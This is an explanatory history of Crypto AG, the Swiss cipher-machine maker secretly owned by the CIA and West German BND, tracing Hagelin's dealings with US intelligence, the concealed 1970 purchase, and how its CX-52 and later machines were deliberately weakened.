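# Crypto AG and the risk that a neutral technology supplier secretly serves one side

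## What was Crypto AG, and why did so many governments trust it?

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made cipher machines, which governments used to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. The Swedish engineer Boris Hagelin opened it in Zug in 1952, and over the following decades it sold equipment to more than 120 countries. From 1970 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), secretly owned the company. The BND gave up its half in 1993–94, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. During those years many of its machines had deliberately weakened encryption so that the owners could read customers' messages. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), published in the Washington Post, described the arrangement and quoted a CIA historian's account of it.

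### What a cipher machine does

Encryption turns a message into text that only the holder of a secret can turn back. A simplified version of what Hagelin's machines did uses only addition. The sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds a second sequence of numbers, called the keystream, to the message letter by letter, going back to 0 after 25. The word SHIP is 18, 7, 8, 15. With the keystream 5, 19, 2, 11, the sums are 23, 0, 10, 0, which is XAKA. The recipient has the same keystream, subtracts it and reads SHIP. The two As in XAKA stand for different letters, so the old method of counting which letters appear most often no longer helps an eavesdropper.

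If the keystream is random, matches the message in length and is never reused, no amount of computing will break the cipher. Governments used such one-time systems, with the keystream punched on paper tape, but a foreign ministry had to supply each embassy with as much tape as the embassy would ever send text. A cipher machine removes the need for all this tape. Its users agree on a short secret setting, the key, and the machine generates a long keystream from it by a fixed set of steps, the algorithm. Two machines of the same model with the same key produce the same keystream. Engineers in the trade call the part that carries out the algorithm the cryptologic.

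Hagelin's mechanical models enciphered text using a set of wheels with movable pins around the rim, and the key was largely how the user set the pins. The operator turned a dial to a letter and pushed down a crank, and the gears printed the enciphered letter on a strip of paper. Someone then sent the result in Morse code to a recipient, who reversed the procedure.

From the 1960s, electronics replaced the wheels. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a long history by the two founders of a Dutch online museum of cipher machines, explains the basic component, the shift register, which is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step the bits move one place to the left, the leftmost bit becomes the next bit of output, and the circuit fills the gap on the right with the sum of the bits in certain chosen cells (counting 1 + 1 as 0). A toy register of four cells that starts at 1000 and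 adds its two leftmost bits puts out 100010011010111 and then repeats. With sixteen cells and a good choice of positions, the sequence runs to 65,535 bits before it repeats. Practical machines combined several registers in more complicated ways. A customer cannot tell by looking at a random-seeming keystream whether an expert could predict it.

Those experts work in signals intelligence, which means gathering intelligence by intercepting communications and breaking any encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA) does this work in the United States, and GCHQ does it in Britain. According to Crypto Museum, the two countries could read the high-level ciphers of most other states, including allies, after the Second World War. The services called a machine "readable" if they could decrypt its traffic with reasonable effort.

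A state that wanted to keep its telegrams private therefore needed ciphers that could withstand some of the best mathematicians in the world, and few states had anyone who could design them. According to a declassified NSA sketch of Hagelin's career, his business revived after 1945 because of the Cold War and the break-up of the colonial empires, which produced dozens of new countries. Each of them needed an army and a diplomatic service that could report home in secret. A new foreign ministry could improvise a cipher that might not be secure, or buy from a great power, which would certainly have codebreakers. The remaining choice was a private firm in a country that seemed to have no stake in reading the messages.

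### From Stockholm to Zug

Hagelin came to cryptography more or less by accident. His father managed the Nobel family's oil fields at Baku, and Hagelin expected to work there too until the Russian Revolution ended the business. According to his 1981 memoir, *The Story of the Hagelin-Cryptos*, Emanuel Nobel asked him to keep an eye on AB Cryptograph, a small Stockholm company that was trying to make money from the inventions of an engineer named Arvid Damm. Hagelin knew nothing about the subject. In 1925 he heard that the Swedish General Staff was testing a German Enigma machine, hurried to the officer in charge and promised him something better within six months. Nobel allowed him 500 kronor, about $134, for a prototype. A mathematician examined the result, and the General Staff adopted it instead of the Enigma.

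Ten years later the French army ordered 5,000 of a pocket-sized printing model, which made the firm financially secure. An order from the United States made Hagelin rich. In 1940, after Germany invaded Norway, he sailed for New York with two dismantled machines and the engineering drawings in his luggage. The US Army adopted an improved version as the M-209, and the typewriter maker Smith & Corona built about 140,000 of them. The contract was worth $8.6 million, and Crypto Museum's breakdown puts Hagelin's gross share at $2.8 million.

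The M-209 was not an especially strong machine. William Friedman, the US Army's leading cryptologist, at first reported unfavorably on it because it was secure in theory but much less so when operators used it carelessly. Miller writes that the Army assumed nearly any enemy could break it given some hours, and accepted this because a message about troop movements loses its value in about that time. An embassy's correspondence stays valuable for longer. Still, its supplier could point to 140,000 machines in American service, a reference no competitor could match. He was also friends with Friedman, and that friendship led in the 1950s to his first secret understandings with US intelligence.

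The company nearly failed after the Second World War. Hagelin returned to Sweden in 1944 expecting good sales, but in 1947 he sold only 54 machines, and he often thought of closing down. Instead, he moved the business to Switzerland in stages. He shifted his development work to Zug in 1948 and incorporated Crypto AG there on 13 May 1952, by his own account with a single employee. Production stayed in Sweden for several more years. The old Stockholm firm went into liquidation in 1958, according to Crypto Museum, while the NSA's sketch dates the move of the whole business to 1959.

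Sources give several compatible reasons for Hagelin's move from Sweden to Zug. In his memoir, Hagelin writes that he wanted to work without interference from the Swedish government, which at the time regarded cipher machines as war material. The NSA's sketch cites a Swedish law that let the state appropriate inventions it needed for defence. Crypto Museum adds Swedish taxes and export rules. Hagelin wanted to sell to Indonesia, Turkey and Egypt, but Sweden's signals intelligence service, the FRA, would not approve the sales. All three countries later bought from Zug, and all three were on the list of Crypto AG customers whose traffic the NSA was targeting in the late 1980s.

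### Why a Swiss address sold machines

Switzerland belonged to neither Cold War alliance, and its export rules were looser than Sweden's. According to Crypto Museum's history of the firm, *Crypto AG*, neutrality let the company do business throughout the world with almost no restrictions. Buyers benefited too. A government that ordered from an American manufacturer needed US permission for the first delivery and every later spare part, and it had to assume that the US government knew what it had bought. Ordering from Crypto AG in Zug seemed to avoid both problems. In this sense, Crypto AG was a neutral supplier, a firm that provides technology to rival parties and claims to take no side.

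Crypto AG sold to rival governments. Miller names India and Pakistan among its customers, along with Latin American military juntas and the Vatican. In 1981 its largest customer was Saudi Arabia, followed by Iran, Italy, Indonesia, Iraq, Libya, Jordan and South Korea. Iran and Iraq were at war that year. Sales had grown from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, and by then, according to Crypto Museum, the firm was the preferred supplier to 80 to 90 percent of the world market for cipher equipment.

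Neutrality doesn't fully explain this, because another Swiss firm, Gretag, in Regensdorf near Zurich, also made excellent machines and courted the same governments. Crypto AG was better known, with a reputation Hagelin had been building since before the war. After 1970 it also had owners who cared more about where the machines went than about profit. They cut prices to keep customers away from Gretag, spread damaging stories about its equipment, and bribed officials. According to the BND's account, one executive flew to Riyadh with ten Rolex watches in his luggage. Sales figures are therefore an imperfect measure of trust. Some buyers chose the machines for reasons other than security, and in Nigeria a company representative found a large shipment still in its packaging in a warehouse two years after the sale.

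Buyers could also have noticed that they did not know who owned the company. Before he opened Crypto AG, Hagelin placed its ownership in a Liechtenstein holding company to save tax, behind a law firm that did not discuss its clients' affairs. An outsider could not have identified the owner even while it was still Hagelin himself. Customers seem to have treated the Swiss address as evidence about the firm, when it was only evidence about Switzerland's alliances and export law.

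The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines. Miller attributes this to their correct suspicion that the company had ties to the West. They could also do without the machines because they had their own cryptographers, and by the early 1950s their systems were almost impenetrable to American codebreakers. These were the two powers whose messages Washington most wanted to read, and the CIA still learned a good deal about them from what other governments wrote home about their dealings with Moscow and Beijing. The Soviet Union also supplied its allies with machines. After it collapsed, the former Eastern Bloc countries no longer wanted Soviet equipment and became a new sales target for Crypto AG. Most of the company's customers were states that could not build a strong cipher themselves, and such states usually find it hard to judge someone else's.

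### How the story is known

The first documentary evidence came from Friedman's papers. He left his library and correspondence to a foundation in Virginia, and the NSA spent years trying to keep the sensitive papers from the public. One internal NSA memorandum lists four boxes that its staff retrieved from his home, which Mrs Friedman called the agency's "search and seizure act". Another concerns files that the foundation's library closed in 1976 at the NSA's request. By 1979, an archivist had reopened them without consulting the agency.

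The agency eventually released its own collection of some 7,600 documents, totaling more than 52,000 pages. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *NSA Releases Historical Material Related to William F. Friedman* (2015) dates the release to 23 April 2015, whereas Crypto Museum puts it in 2014. The declassification stamp on the NSA's sketch of Hagelin is from June 2014, so the documents may have been cleared some months before they were published. Crypto Museum counts more than 400 that relate to Hagelin or his company. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, uses them to trace how Friedman carried a proposal to Zug and how Hagelin promptly accepted it. But the NSA had blacked out much of the text, and the papers end with Friedman's career, so they could not show who owned the company after 1970.

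That part came out on 11 February 2020, when the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF published together after an investigation of more than two years. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* page on the press coverage also credits the Dutch radio programme Argos with a part in it. The journalists had obtained two secret histories: a 96-page account that the CIA's internal historical branch completed in 2004, and an oral history that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008. The CIA and the BND declined to comment, and American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine. Later in 2020, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found further records in Swiss archives, so the leak is no longer the only evidence for the central claim.

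The details rest largely on the CIA and BND histories, which need to be read with more care. Participants and their colleagues wrote both, and Miller notes that they present the operation as a triumph and mostly avoid the question of what the United States knew about atrocities committed by governments whose messages it was reading. The two services also contradict each other on some points. The CIA maintains that it kept sharing the intelligence with the Germans after the BND left, but a BND officer maintains that the Americans altered the algorithms so that the Germans could no longer read the messages. There are also plain mistakes. The CIA's historian writes that Peter Jenks, an NSA mathematician who designed some of the weakened algorithms, died of cancer in 1979, but Crypto Museum points out that he left the agency that year and died ten years later.

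Outside historians also cannot check the texts in full. The Post's reporters read all of the documents, but their source insisted that they publish only excerpts. Crypto Museum holds what it describes as an undated draft of the CIA history but will not release it because it contains people's real names. The CIA history was finished in 2004, so it does not cover the company's last fourteen years under the agency. The operation's 2018 end date comes from current and former officials who spoke to the Post.

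Hagelin's memoir is an example of what the public could read while the operation was running. In the introduction, which he signed in Zug in the spring of 1981, he thanks his father, his colleagues and Emanuel Nobel. He says he retired in 1970 but does not mention that he sold the company in June 1970.

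## How did two intelligence services come to own it without being seen?

Hagelin had cooperated secretly with American intelligence for almost twenty years when he sold the company in June 1970. He began by promising to keep his best machines from certain governments. Later he took payment for this under a written contract, and by the late 1960s he was selling machines whose encryption the NSA had designed. The arrangement depended on his personal goodwill, and he was 77 at the time of the sale.

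### An unwritten understanding

In the autumn of 1946, William Friedman visited Hagelin's Swedish factory to learn about a planned new series, the CX machines. Their wheels would advance irregularly, which would defeat the methods codebreakers used against the older models. Friedman warned in his report that if Hagelin kept improving his designs, the United States would eventually find foreign messages much harder to read. Most countries used Hagelin equipment, so one improved model could keep American codebreakers from reading most countries' messages.

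Hagelin came to Washington in January 1950 hoping for a large army order, but got none because the Americans were about to introduce their own machine for NATO. Friedman made him a different offer. As Crypto Museum reconstructs it, Hagelin would sell only readable machines and the CIA would control sales of the CX. In return he would get $700,000, a consultancy at $600 a month and help moving his family to the United States. A committee of the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA), the NSA's predecessor, rejected the plan because it did not trust him. Friedman tried again in 1951. AFSA's director circulated Friedman's draft report on the company before a meeting about it, in a memorandum that has since been declassified, *Negotiations with Mr. Hagelin* (1951). A revised proposal failed that June.

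Miller, drawing on the CIA's history, describes a success in the same year, when Friedman and Hagelin shook hands on a deal over dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington. Under the deal, only countries approved by the United States could buy the most advanced models. Other customers would get older, weaker ones, and Hagelin would receive up to $700,000 for lost sales. The two accounts are compatible if the two men reached an agreement that Friedman's superiors would not yet endorse. *Operation Rubicon* (Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, 2020), by three University of Warwick researchers, dates the agreement to 1953, when the first NSA director, Ralph Canine, authorised a new round of talks. Nobody put the terms in writing, so there is no signed document to confirm the date.

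Hagelin acted as if he had a contract anyway. He gave AFSA details of his customers, and in 1952 he sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to examine. AFSA had made Friedman his case officer, the person who manages an intelligence source. Hagelin felt loyal to the United States and still hoped for orders. He was also under some pressure, because surplus M-209s were flooding the market in breach of his wartime contract, and the Americans could release more if he stopped cooperating.

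In the 1953 talks, Hagelin promised the United States the right of first refusal if he ever wanted to sell the company, and a veto over any other buyer if it declined. Friedman kept up his visits. According to his *Report of Visit to Crypto A.G. (Hagelin)* (Friedman, 1955), he spent several days in Zug in February 1955 with Hagelin and Hagelin's son Bo to learn how their new machines were progressing.

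Accounts differ on how well Hagelin kept his word. Kornbluh (2020) writes in *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years* that the deal allowed the NSA to dictate where the company sold breakable and unbreakable machines, and Miller writes that Hagelin honoured it from the outset. However, Crypto Museum reports that in 1957, with unsold CX-52s piling up, he secretly began selling them to barred countries and shipped 347 that year. The Americans had been slow to deliver their side of the bargain and had no contract to hold him to.

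### SPARTAN, the contract of 1960

Hagelin had planned to retire in 1957. He could leave the company to Bo, with whom he had fallen out, or sell it to Siemens, the German electronics group. Friedman reminded him that he could also sell to the Americans. The NSA disliked the idea and in May 1958 handed its files to the CIA. John Ferguson, an American lawyer in Paris, drew up a plan much like the eventual purchase. The CIA would pay $2 million through a Swiss shell company, and a German businessman, Eric Warburg, would set up a firm to pose as the owner. The plan collapsed in 1959, when accountants valued Crypto AG at less than $2 million and the NSA withdrew its consent.

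The CIA settled for a licensing agreement, code-named SPARTAN, signed on 10 November 1960. Hagelin remained the owner and could sell anything to NATO members, Switzerland and Sweden. A chart attached to the contract set out the restrictions on sales to everyone else. Crypto Museum does not reproduce the chart, but its account of Latin America shows how the restrictions worked. Hagelin had assumed he was free to sell there until the NSA admitted in 1960 that it was very sensitive about the region. He stopped advertising the CX-52 south of the Mexican border and persuaded Brazil to exchange secure machines it had already bought for ones whose messages could be read.

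Sources disagree about how much the CIA paid. Crypto Museum gives $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year for consultancy, while Miller gives $855,000 and $70,000 a year. The CIA paid further compensation in four instalments after it tightened the restrictions in 1963, which may explain part of the difference. The contract ran for at least five years, then renewed annually. The CIA also paid $10,000 a year to promote sales in unprofitable countries where the NSA wanted customers to use equipment it could read.

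The move to electronic machines changed the purpose of the arrangement. SPARTAN had started as a denial operation, which keeps good equipment away from certain buyers. But Crypto AG's engineers had almost no experience with electronics, and from 1965 the NSA supplied the encryption logic for the firm's first electronic machine, the H-460. The CIA could now put a machine whose messages the NSA could read into any ministry that trusted Crypto AG. The CIA hadn't planned for this outcome, and it could lose the whole arrangement if Hagelin died or sold the firm to someone else.

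### The French and German bid

Hagelin's wife died in November 1966, and the CIA worried that he would soon retire. Early in January 1967, André Mueller of the French cipher bureau offered to buy the company for the French and German governments. On 23 January Hagelin telephoned his CIA case officer and asked for an urgent meeting. CIA officials questioned Sture Nyberg, who ran the firm day to day, and learned that Wilhelm Göing of the German cipher authority, the ZfCh, had made the same offer two months earlier.

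Miller writes that Hagelin rebuffed the French. Crypto Museum describes him as less decided, holding off because he wanted American consent. That October the ZfCh told Nyberg that it had the money ready, 25 to 30 million Swiss francs. Hagelin hesitated to raise this with the CIA, and nothing happened in 1968. In early 1969 he began pressing the Americans for a decision. Göing flew to Washington and asked whether the Americans wanted to be partners.

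The NSA turned him down in March. According to Dobson and her colleagues, the agency believed Crypto AG's customers already weakened their own communications through poor procedures, so owning the company would add little. It reconsidered in September, when the Germans were ready to go ahead. The CIA's director, Richard Helms, approved the purchase on condition that the Germans exclude the French, and they did.

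The BND could not cover its share of the price from its ordinary budget and did not want to tell politicians about the deal. So it asked Siemens to provide the money and become half-owner, but Siemens backed out in December 1969. The BND then had to brief the chancellor's intelligence coordinator, who was delighted and raised the money.

Nobody told Bo Hagelin about the sale, though he sold the company's machines in the Americas and might have expected to inherit the company. The CIA feared that he would try to stop the sale or expose the buyers. He died in a car crash near Washington in November 1970, five months after the sale, and Miller reports no indications of foul play.

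### The purchase and the paper trail

Hagelin transferred the shares to the BND on 4 June 1970. Under a memorandum of understanding dated 12 June, the BND passed half of them to the CIA. The services called the company MINERVA and their joint operation THESAURUS, which they renamed RUBICON in 1987.

Miller puts the price at about $5.75 million. Crypto Museum gives 25 million francs, which it converts to about $7 million. At the fixed exchange rate of the time, roughly 4.37 francs to the dollar, that sum was worth $5.7 million, which is closer to Miller's figure. Hagelin received the money in three instalments over two years and insisted on a pension for his second wife.

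To hide the sale, the buyers reused Hagelin's Liechtenstein holding company, Anstalt Europäische Handelsgesellschaft (AEH). Its owner on paper was Anstalt Domar, which belonged to the law firm Marxer and Goop. The lawyers had drawn up a blank assignment, a form that named the initial owner and left a space for the next one, which nobody ever filled in. Ownership went with bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds them. Hagelin's private foundation had held the shares since the 1950s. Selling the company meant handing them over, and no public register recorded the change.

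In June 1970 the paper passed through several hands. The Bundesvermögensverwaltung, West Germany's federal property administration, sent the purchase money to a Munich trust company, Deutsche Treuhand-Gesellschaft, now part of KPMG. The trust company bought the rights in AEH from Hagelin's foundation and received a new blank assignment from the Liechtenstein lawyers. It passed this to the property administration, which the BND often used as a cover, and the administration gave it to the BND. The CIA's half rested on the memorandum of 12 June, which a CIA officer in Munich and his BND counterpart signed. Crypto Museum's account shows how little each participant was supposed to know:

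| Participant | Role | Supposed owner |
|---|---|---|
| Marxer and Goop | Administered the Liechtenstein entities | The Munich trust company |
| Deutsche Treuhand-Gesellschaft | Acted as fiduciary | The federal property administration |
| Federal property administration | Passed on the money and the paper | The BND alone |
| French and Swedish intelligence | Were to hear that a sale had taken place | Siemens |
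| Motorola's chief executive | Agreed to build hardware for NSA designs | Siemens |

Even if the Liechtenstein lawyers had talked, they could have named only a trust company in Munich. According to the BND's history, their annual fee was "less for the extensive work but more for their silence and acceptance". The trust company's staff could have revealed more, because they knew they were acting for the German state, but they did not know about the intelligence service behind the property administration or about the Americans.

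The company eventually used this secrecy to defend itself. When press reports revived the allegations around 2000, its chief executive, Armin Huber, argued that no third party could be involved because the Liechtenstein entity owned the firm. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliamentary inquiry by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, officially confirmed that foreign intelligence services had owned it and found that Swiss intelligence had reliably known this from autumn 1993.

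### Siemens, Motorola and Intercom Associates

The owners also prepared a cover story in case someone got past the lawyers. Siemens had declined to buy a share, but it agreed to say that it owned the company if the question ever became pressing. The claim would have been believable because Siemens was visibly involved in the business. It supplied an advisory board, the Beirat, which helped with new products, and according to Miller it took 5 percent of Crypto AG's sales in return. Several Crypto AG managers also came from Siemens. An investigator who found German influence at the company might therefore have accepted a commercial explanation and looked no further.

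The advisory board was also a route for secret designs. The ZfCh gave its instructions to Siemens, which passed them to Crypto AG's engineers as technical advice. The Americans used Intercom Associates, a CIA cover company whose consultants included NSA staff. These consultants visited Zug to advise on algorithms, and from 1974 they also worked through Motorola.

Motorola became involved because Crypto AG was struggling to finish a new electronic machine, later sold as the HC-570. Intercom Associates approached Bob Galvin, Motorola's chief executive, and told him that the CIA and NSA were behind the designs, but let him believe that Siemens owned Crypto AG. Motorola put the NSA's algorithm into software on one of its own microprocessors and delivered prototypes in September 1975. The US government promised to cover any losses on the project, and Motorola could use any technology that resulted.

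These arrangements made the algorithms seem to come from large electronics companies, which were a plausible source. Crypto AG's engineers would otherwise have wondered why a Swiss firm was taking its algorithms from strangers. But the officers involved did not always maintain their cover carefully. At a meeting at Motorola in August 1975, some posed as Intercom consultants but gave their real names, which a Crypto AG employee wrote in the minutes. A newspaper obtained the minutes twenty years later.

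### Who inside the company knew

The two services made policy at periodic conferences, which Crypto Museum describes as covert board meetings. At first, only one member of the official board knew who owned the company: Nyberg, who became chief executive in 1970. The CIA ran its side from a secret base in Munich, which was for a time in an attic next to the US consulate. The BND kept the accounts and, according to its own history, delivered the CIA's share of the profits in cash in an underground car park.

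Nyberg's successor, Heinz Wagner, came from Siemens with no background in cryptography. The NSA trained him in the autumn of 1975, and he took over in January 1976. According to Miller, every chief executive up to 2001 knew of the intelligence services' role, and the last one, Giuliano Otth, probably did too. Otth's company declined to comment on Crypto AG's history. Zug4You (2020), a local news site, reported that Robert Schlup, Crypto AG's last president, cited his own files in denying that he had known of CIA or BND ownership.

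The secret was harder to keep in the research department, where people understood the machines. After Wagner dismissed its head, Peter Frutiger, in 1977, the services wanted a successor who knew the secret. They took candidates from Siemens, but none could both run the department and protect the operation. They then recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor recommended by Sweden's signals intelligence service. He came to Munich in 1979 for what looked like job interviews with Crypto AG and Siemens executives. During a break, a BND officer asked him whether he now understood who owned the company, and introduced him to a CIA officer. Widman immediately agreed to work with them. He became the firm's scientific adviser, with direct access to the chief executive.

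Frutiger himself is harder to classify. The CIA's historian writes that Frutiger had worked out the secret. In a 2020 interview, Frutiger claimed that he had been fully aware of the secret, had cooperated with the CIA and NSA, and had left voluntarily for reasons of conscience. The minutes from Motorola, which list him as present, support the first part of this claim but not his account of how he left.

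Most of the workforce, which grew to more than 250 people in the 1970s, did not know that intelligence services owned the company. Managers let engineers think that the outside designs came from the consulting arrangement with Siemens. When engineers began to doubt this, Wagner truthfully told a few researchers that the company was not entirely free to do as it liked, but he did not reveal the Americans' role. The researchers assumed he meant restrictions imposed by the German government, and for a while they asked fewer questions.

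### The quarrel over allies

The partners agreed at first that all NATO countries, Sweden and Switzerland could buy secure machines, but the NSA soon wanted exceptions. Over the years Spain, Greece, Italy, Turkey, Portugal and Belgium all lost their right to buy them. The BND objected and wanted the company to keep two versions of the encryption logic, a secure one for allies and a readable one for everyone else. The Americans wanted to sell readable machines to almost anyone.

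Miller reports that Wolbert Smidt, a former BND director, complained in the German history that the Americans treated allies just as they treated Third World countries. Another BND official remarked that for Americans "in the world of intelligence there were no friends".

German officials recalled this long after the BND had left, and they had an interest in appearing the more scrupulous partner. The BND stayed for over two decades despite its objections and spent its share of the profits on other operations. But the outcome supports their description of the dispute, since all six countries were on the NSA's target list by the late 1980s. An equal shareholding did not give the Germans an effective veto, perhaps partly because they depended on the NSA for both algorithms and intercepted messages.

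The partners also kept secrets from each other. The CIA and NSA told Britain's GCHQ about the operation without informing the Germans, which caused a serious breach of trust when it came out in 1973. In November 1972 Frank Raven, an NSA official, refused to explain to the ZfCh how to break the H-460 because its design predated the purchase. He agreed the following spring, on condition that nobody wrote anything down.

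### The German exit and the end of the firm

The company had its first year without a profit in 1987, which turned it from a source of income into an expense for the BND. Germany had also reunified, and its government worried about how European partners would react if they learned of its role. The arrest of a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, in Iran in 1992 and the publicity after his release made exposure look likely.

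Sources date the German exit to either 1993 or 1994 because it took over a year. In May 1993 BND president Konrad Porzner told CIA director James Woolsey that things could not go on as they were. Miller reports that on 9 September the CIA's station chief in Germany agreed to buy the German shares for $17 million. Crypto Museum dates the memorandum of understanding to both 11 and 16 December and reports an advance of $12 million. In February 1994 the Munich trust company valued the shares, which had cost about $3 million in 1970, at $17.1 million. The CIA paid the balance on 30 June 1994 and received the bearer shares.

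The Liechtenstein lawyers took no part in this transfer because their paperwork did not have to change. The trust company gave up its role as fiduciary, and the CIA found a replacement, code-named SOCRATES. In June the board learned that the agreement with the Siemens advisory board would end.

From then on the CIA owned a company that could not support itself. The agency's historian writes that by the mid-1990s Crypto AG "would have gone out of business but for infusions from the U.S. government". It also became harder to get the money to Zug without leaving a trail, because the CIA had been sending it through Swiss banks and the Swiss authorities were becoming stricter about money laundering, partly because of American pressure. The subsidies let the CIA keep its access, because many governments had not yet replaced their old machines.

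The company sold its headquarters in 2017 and split up its business in 2018. Otth and other managers bought the Swiss part, now CyOne Security, whose only customer is the Swiss government. The Swedish entrepreneur Andreas Linde bought the international business and the brand. Former and current officials put the deals' total value at $50 to $70 million. Crypto Museum dates the legal liquidation of Crypto AG to 31 October 2019, though accounts of the operation usually give 2018 as the end of the firm. The successor to Marxer and Goop, which had helped to conceal Hagelin's sale 48 years earlier, handled the liquidation.

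The bearer shares hid the owners' identities to the end. Linde told the Post that he never learned who the shareholders were while negotiating to buy their business, and that he had dismissed the old allegations as rumours.

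## How were the machines weakened, and why did testing not show it?

The owners needed machines that customers would accept as secure but whose messages the NSA and the ZfCh could still read. Their methods became subtler. In the 1950s Hagelin sold certain governments a weaker model in the same metal case as the strong one. By 1981 Crypto AG was delivering an algorithm that withstood an advanced mathematical attack and still gave the owners access. The later machines had a backdoor, a weakness that the designers deliberately built in for those who knew of it.

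### How a pin-and-lug machine works

The Swiss National Museum, in *The CX-52 cipher machine and an espionage scandal* (2020), says the CX-52 looks like a cash register. Six wheels sit side by side at the front. Each has between 25 and 47 pins around its rim, and the user sets each pin as active or inactive. A drum behind the wheels has 32 bars running along it. The bars carry small movable lugs, each lined up with one of the six wheels. The pin and lug settings make up most of the key.

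For each letter of the message, the operator pulls a lever and the drum turns once. Every wheel presents one pin. If that pin is active, an arm swings into the path of the wheel's lugs, and each bar with a lug there slides to the left. These bars act like the teeth of a gear, and each turns the print wheel by one letter. Suppose wheel 1 has lugs on 3 bars, wheel 2 on 7 other bars and wheel 3 on another 11. If only wheels 1 and 3 present active pins, the print wheel turns 14 places, and 14 is the next number in the keystream. The machine subtracts the message letter from this number, so the same operation also deciphers the message.

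Then the wheels move and present new pins. In the wartime M-209, all six advanced one step after every letter. They had 26, 25, 23, 21, 19 and 17 pins, numbers with no common factor, so the keystream repeated only after 26 × 25 × 23 × 21 × 19 × 17 = 101,405,850 letters. But the smallest wheel presented the same pin every 17 letters, so a codebreaker could compare the 1st, 18th and 35th letters, and so on, and find the traces of one wheel at a time.

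The CX-52 removed this regularity by using extra teeth on some of its bars to move the wheels by amounts that depended on the pins and lugs. According to a 1954 NSA study quoted in Wessel's *The Hagelin Cryptographers C-52 and CX-52* (2021), any CX-52 traffic was expected to severely strain the agency's facilities.

### Weaker machines in the same case

Crypto AG could keep a government from using the CX-52 by selling it a weaker machine. According to Wessel, Friedman proposed in February 1955 that Hagelin's company offer the C-52 to countries the NSA considered unfriendly and not mention the CX-52 to them. The two machines had identical housings and shared many parts. In the C-52s that Wessel inspected, the discs inside the drum were slightly larger and blocked the wheel movement at all but two of the 32 bar positions, so the wheels stepped regularly, as in the M-209. Crypto AG called the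 C-52 a Class 1 machine and the CX-52 a Class 2 machine. Crypto Museum says it is generally assumed that the NSA could easily break Class 1 machines by automated means. Among the pocket machines, the CD-55 was the less secure version of the CD-57.

Even a customer who ordered a CX-52 could not be sure which machine had arrived. Hagelin and the NSA used secret letters for versions with different bars and wheels, and these letters did not appear on the machine. They became public through an accident of censorship. In 2014 the NSA released three copies of Friedman's 1955 report with different passages blacked out, and a reader who lays them side by side learns more than any one copy reveals. Crypto Museum's *Hagelin CX-52* ranks the versions:

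| Version | How the wheels move | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| CX-52a | Each wheel advances 0 to 5 steps per letter | Strongest of the three lettered versions |
| CX-52b | All wheels advance together, 1 to 32 steps | Weaker |
| CX-52c | As in the M-209 | Weakest |
| CX-52/RT | Punched one-time tape replaces the wheels | Unbreakable if used properly |

The CX-52b shows how a small change can help a codebreaker. When its print wheel turned n places, its wheels advanced 32 − n steps. So anyone who worked out part of the keystream from a guessed message also learned, almost exactly, how the wheels had moved.

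A January 1955 price list shows a standard machine at $590 and a standard bar at $1, so the bars that distinguished a CX-52a from a CX-52b cost about $32. Both models carried the same name plate.

Surviving machines don't show a simple pattern in which friends got strong versions and targets got weak ones. Crypto Museum's *CX-52 collection* includes a CX-52a from the Argentine foreign office and CX-52c machines from the Netherlands and Switzerland. A customer might have ordered the weakest version because it was the only one that could exchange messages with older Hagelin equipment.

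Wessel describes a more suspicious case, a C-52 for the Arabic market with a 30-letter alphabet. Only 27 of its bars could turn the print wheel, so it could shift a letter by 0 to 27 places, and two of the thirty possible shifts never occurred. A codebreaker who knew the position of the print wheels could therefore rule out two message letters for each enciphered letter and use this to reject wrong guesses. The drum had spare bars that could have supplied the missing shifts. Wessel leaves open whether the factory did this on purpose or fitted the same bars it used for 26-letter alphabets.

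### Manuals that gave different advice

Each combination of wheel positions in the CX-52 leads to exactly one next combination, but because the wheels move irregularly, two different combinations can lead to the same one. With an unlucky choice of pins and lugs, the wheels run into a small loop, and the keystream repeats long before they have gone through all their positions. A codebreaker can exploit this by comparing stretches of text enciphered with the same keystream.

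The Norwegian armed forces' Cipher Board discovered the problem early. It studied the design for six weeks and in May 1952 sent NATO an analysis, which Norway declassified in 2020. The board found it very easy to set up a short cycle and virtually impossible to choose a key that was certain to give a long one, because nobody knew a method for finding such keys. Crypto Museum thinks the Norwegians probably had a prototype and that Hagelin corrected some of the faults. But short cycles remained possible, so neither the US Army nor NATO adopted the CX-52. Hagelin wrote in his memoir that compiling keys with long enough periods took great mathematical competence.

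Most customers had to rely on the manual to learn how to use the machine securely. Around 1963 the NSA and the CIA agreed to rewrite the manuals so that, as Crypto Museum puts it, "different customers would get a different understanding of secure operation". The NSA had promised to write such manuals under the earlier unwritten agreement but never did. This method did not alter the machine, so an expert who examined a customer's CX-52 would have found a strong design, while the customer's clerks would have kept choosing weak keys as instructed.

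Some physical evidence supports the existence of this practice. In 1963 Crypto AG supplied CX-52s to the French Gendarmerie with a manual that had the same document number as the ordinary one but contained more suggestions for proper use. The company clearly gave customers different advice. The two manuals are weaker evidence that it deliberately made the ordinary version poor, and Crypto Museum says only that some manuals may have been rigged.

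### The long cycle of the CX-52M

Peter Jenks, the NSA mathematician, found a way to sell customers a weakness as an improvement. Customers worried about short cycles, so he designed a wheel motion that always gave a long cycle. Crypto AG advertised the resulting machine, the CX-52M, as more secure, and customers ordered it in large numbers. According to Crypto Museum, Hagelin knew that the NSA could break the new motion and said nothing.

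Wessel reproduces the stepping rule from company instructions dated 1962. Wheel 1 advances one step for every letter. Wheel 2 advances only when wheel 1 presents an active pin. Wheel 3 advances when wheel 1 or wheel 2 presents one, and so on up to wheel 6, which advances when any of the first five wheels presents one. Each wheel has 47 positions. According to the instructions, the wheels go through every possible combination, more than 10,000,000,000, before they return to the start.

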